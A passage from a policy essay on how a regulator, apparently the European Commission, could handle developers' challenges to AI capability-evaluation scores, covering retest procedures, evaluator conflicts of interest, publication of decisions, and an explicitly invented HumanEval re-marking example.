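Suspending all duties during a challenge would reward developers for filing weak ones. Duties to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft are most useful while people are using it, so they should continue. The regulator could postpone some expensive work, such as a new round of adversarial testing, if the model is close to the cut-off and the developer has identified a plausible fault. In the EU, such a postponement would probably require a change in the law.

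Uuk also suggests letting the Commission order interim measures after it has opened proceedings. The final regulation still provides for them only before that point. A wider power would make postponing some duties less risky, because the Commission could act quickly if new evidence of danger appeared during the dispute.

A developer might have 21 days to file a challenge, and the regulator 45 days to decide it. These limits would not suit every test, because running a new agent test could easily take longer than re-marking 200 multiple-choice answers. Uuk wants evaluation periods to reflect the complexity and risk of the model.

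The law should also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the classification lapses, the developer of a dangerous model could escape its duties because the regulator is understaffed. If the classification stands, the regulator has little reason to decide quickly. It may be better for an outside expert to take over the decision. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for audit disputes that the normal review cannot settle, provided it does not significantly delay the audit.

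### Who should run a retest

An independent body should run any retest, because the developer benefits from a lower score and the original testers may want to defend their work. Under its 2026 regulation, the Commission can keep a list of approved experts and appoint members of its scientific panel directly. A similar list could supply experts for retests, as long as none of them judged a test they had designed.

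Independent evaluators are hard to find because many qualified people have worked for AI companies. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have had jobs in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. He would delay such a rule for AI until 2 August 2028. Before then, evaluators could come straight from AI companies if they had no current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. He would also bar them from working for a provider for 12 months after their appointment. The delay is a reasonable compromise, but a developer could still worry that an expert who had recently worked for a competitor would judge its model harshly. Published declarations of interest would at least let the developer object to such an expert.

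A retest should use unseen questions of similar difficulty. If the cut-off is another model's score, that model should answer them too, because otherwise an easier set of questions could look like an increase in ability. Paskov and colleagues recommend portable test software, which would make it easier for the new testers to reproduce the original settings.

The regulator could show the original questions on the same terms as the Commission shows confidential documents to outside experts in its proceedings for fines. The Commission can make the experts read the documents at its own premises, and experts who take a job with the provider or another company in the same markets within three years must tell the Commission. Brundage and colleagues would also have companies promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without permission. They suggest hiding recognisable marker text in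 the tests to help auditors detect later whether a model was trained on them. The questions could still leak, so the regulator should replace any that many people have seen.

### Publication and outsiders

Publishing decisions on contested scores would help other developers with the same problem and let critics look for mistakes. Uuk wants the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations, with trade secrets removed. For a contested score, the summary should include the original and corrected scores, any fault the regulator accepted and the reasons for the decision. The regulator could leave out dangerous details and secret test questions. Some companies may dislike the publicity, but if decisions stay private, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator treats similar cases alike.

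Uuk also wants civil society groups, independent researchers and affected companies to be able to submit evidence in enforcement proceedings. People can already report suspected violations through the Commission's complaint and whistleblower tools, but a researcher who finds a low score suspicious may have no evidence that the provider broke a rule. A right to submit evidence about the score itself would cover such cases. When a company complains about its model supplier, Uuk would keep the company's identity confidential by default, because the supplier could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access.

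Competitors could misuse an outsider's right to complain by filing weak claims against each other. The same requirement to identify a specific fault would limit this. An outsider probably doesn't need a full hearing, but should get a reasoned answer within a fixed time. If the complaint leads the regulator to propose a higher classification, the developer should have a chance to respond.

The power to correct mistakes should also apply whether or not the correction helps the developer. The Commission can reopen a closed case about a fine if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A similar rule for classification would let it reconsider any score that rested on a serious fault.

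### One invented case under two procedures

Suppose a model scores 1.05 on the JRC index, where the cut-off is GPT-4o's score of 0.99. The developer alleges that the model passed eight HumanEval tasks with programs that do not work, because the tests are too lenient. Each of HumanEval's 164 tasks is worth about 0.012 on the index. All the facts here, including GPT-4o's corrected result, are invented.

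Under an open appeal, the developer chooses the evidence, its duties stop during the dispute and the regulator has no deadline. After five months, the regulator agrees that all eight tasks are faulty and counts them as failures. The model's score falls to 0.95 and it leaves the class. If the regulator had removed the eight tasks instead, a model that had passed 148 of the 164 would have scored 1.04 and stayed in the class. The rules should therefore specify how to correct a faulty question before anyone knows which method helps the developer.

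Under an independent recheck, the duties continue while experts have 45 days to re-mark 164 answers from this model and 164 from GPT-4o. At ten minutes per answer, this takes about 55 hours. The experts confirm the eight faulty passes but also find two working programs that the tests had rejected, so the model loses a net six passes and scores 0.98. GPT-4o loses five, which lowers the cut-off to 0.93.

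| | Open appeal | Independent recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | Eight chosen by the developer | All 164, for both models |
| Corrected score | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Cut-off | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Duties during the dispute | Suspended | In force |
| Result | Leaves the class | Stays in the class |

The model is still close to the cut-off, so the experts give both models new questions. The model leads GPT-4o by 0.07 on these, compared with 0.05 after the re-marking. If the comparison on each set of questions has a standard error of 0.13, the average lead of 0.06 implies about a 74% chance that the model is at least as capable as GPT-4o. It stays in the class unless the regulator requires 95% confidence.

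The developer could have won under this procedure too. If its model had been 0.15 behind on the new questions, it would have been 0.05 behind on average, with about a 29% chance of being at least as capable as GPT-4o. The model would have left the class under a rule that treats both mistakes as equally bad, but not under one that treats a missed trigger as nine times as bad as a false one.

The recheck also affects another developer, which has not complained. Its model had scored 0.96, just below the original cut-off, and had passed only one of the faulty tasks. Its corrected score is 0.95, which is above the new cut-off of 0.93. The regulator should notify that developer of the proposed classification and give it the same opportunity to respond.
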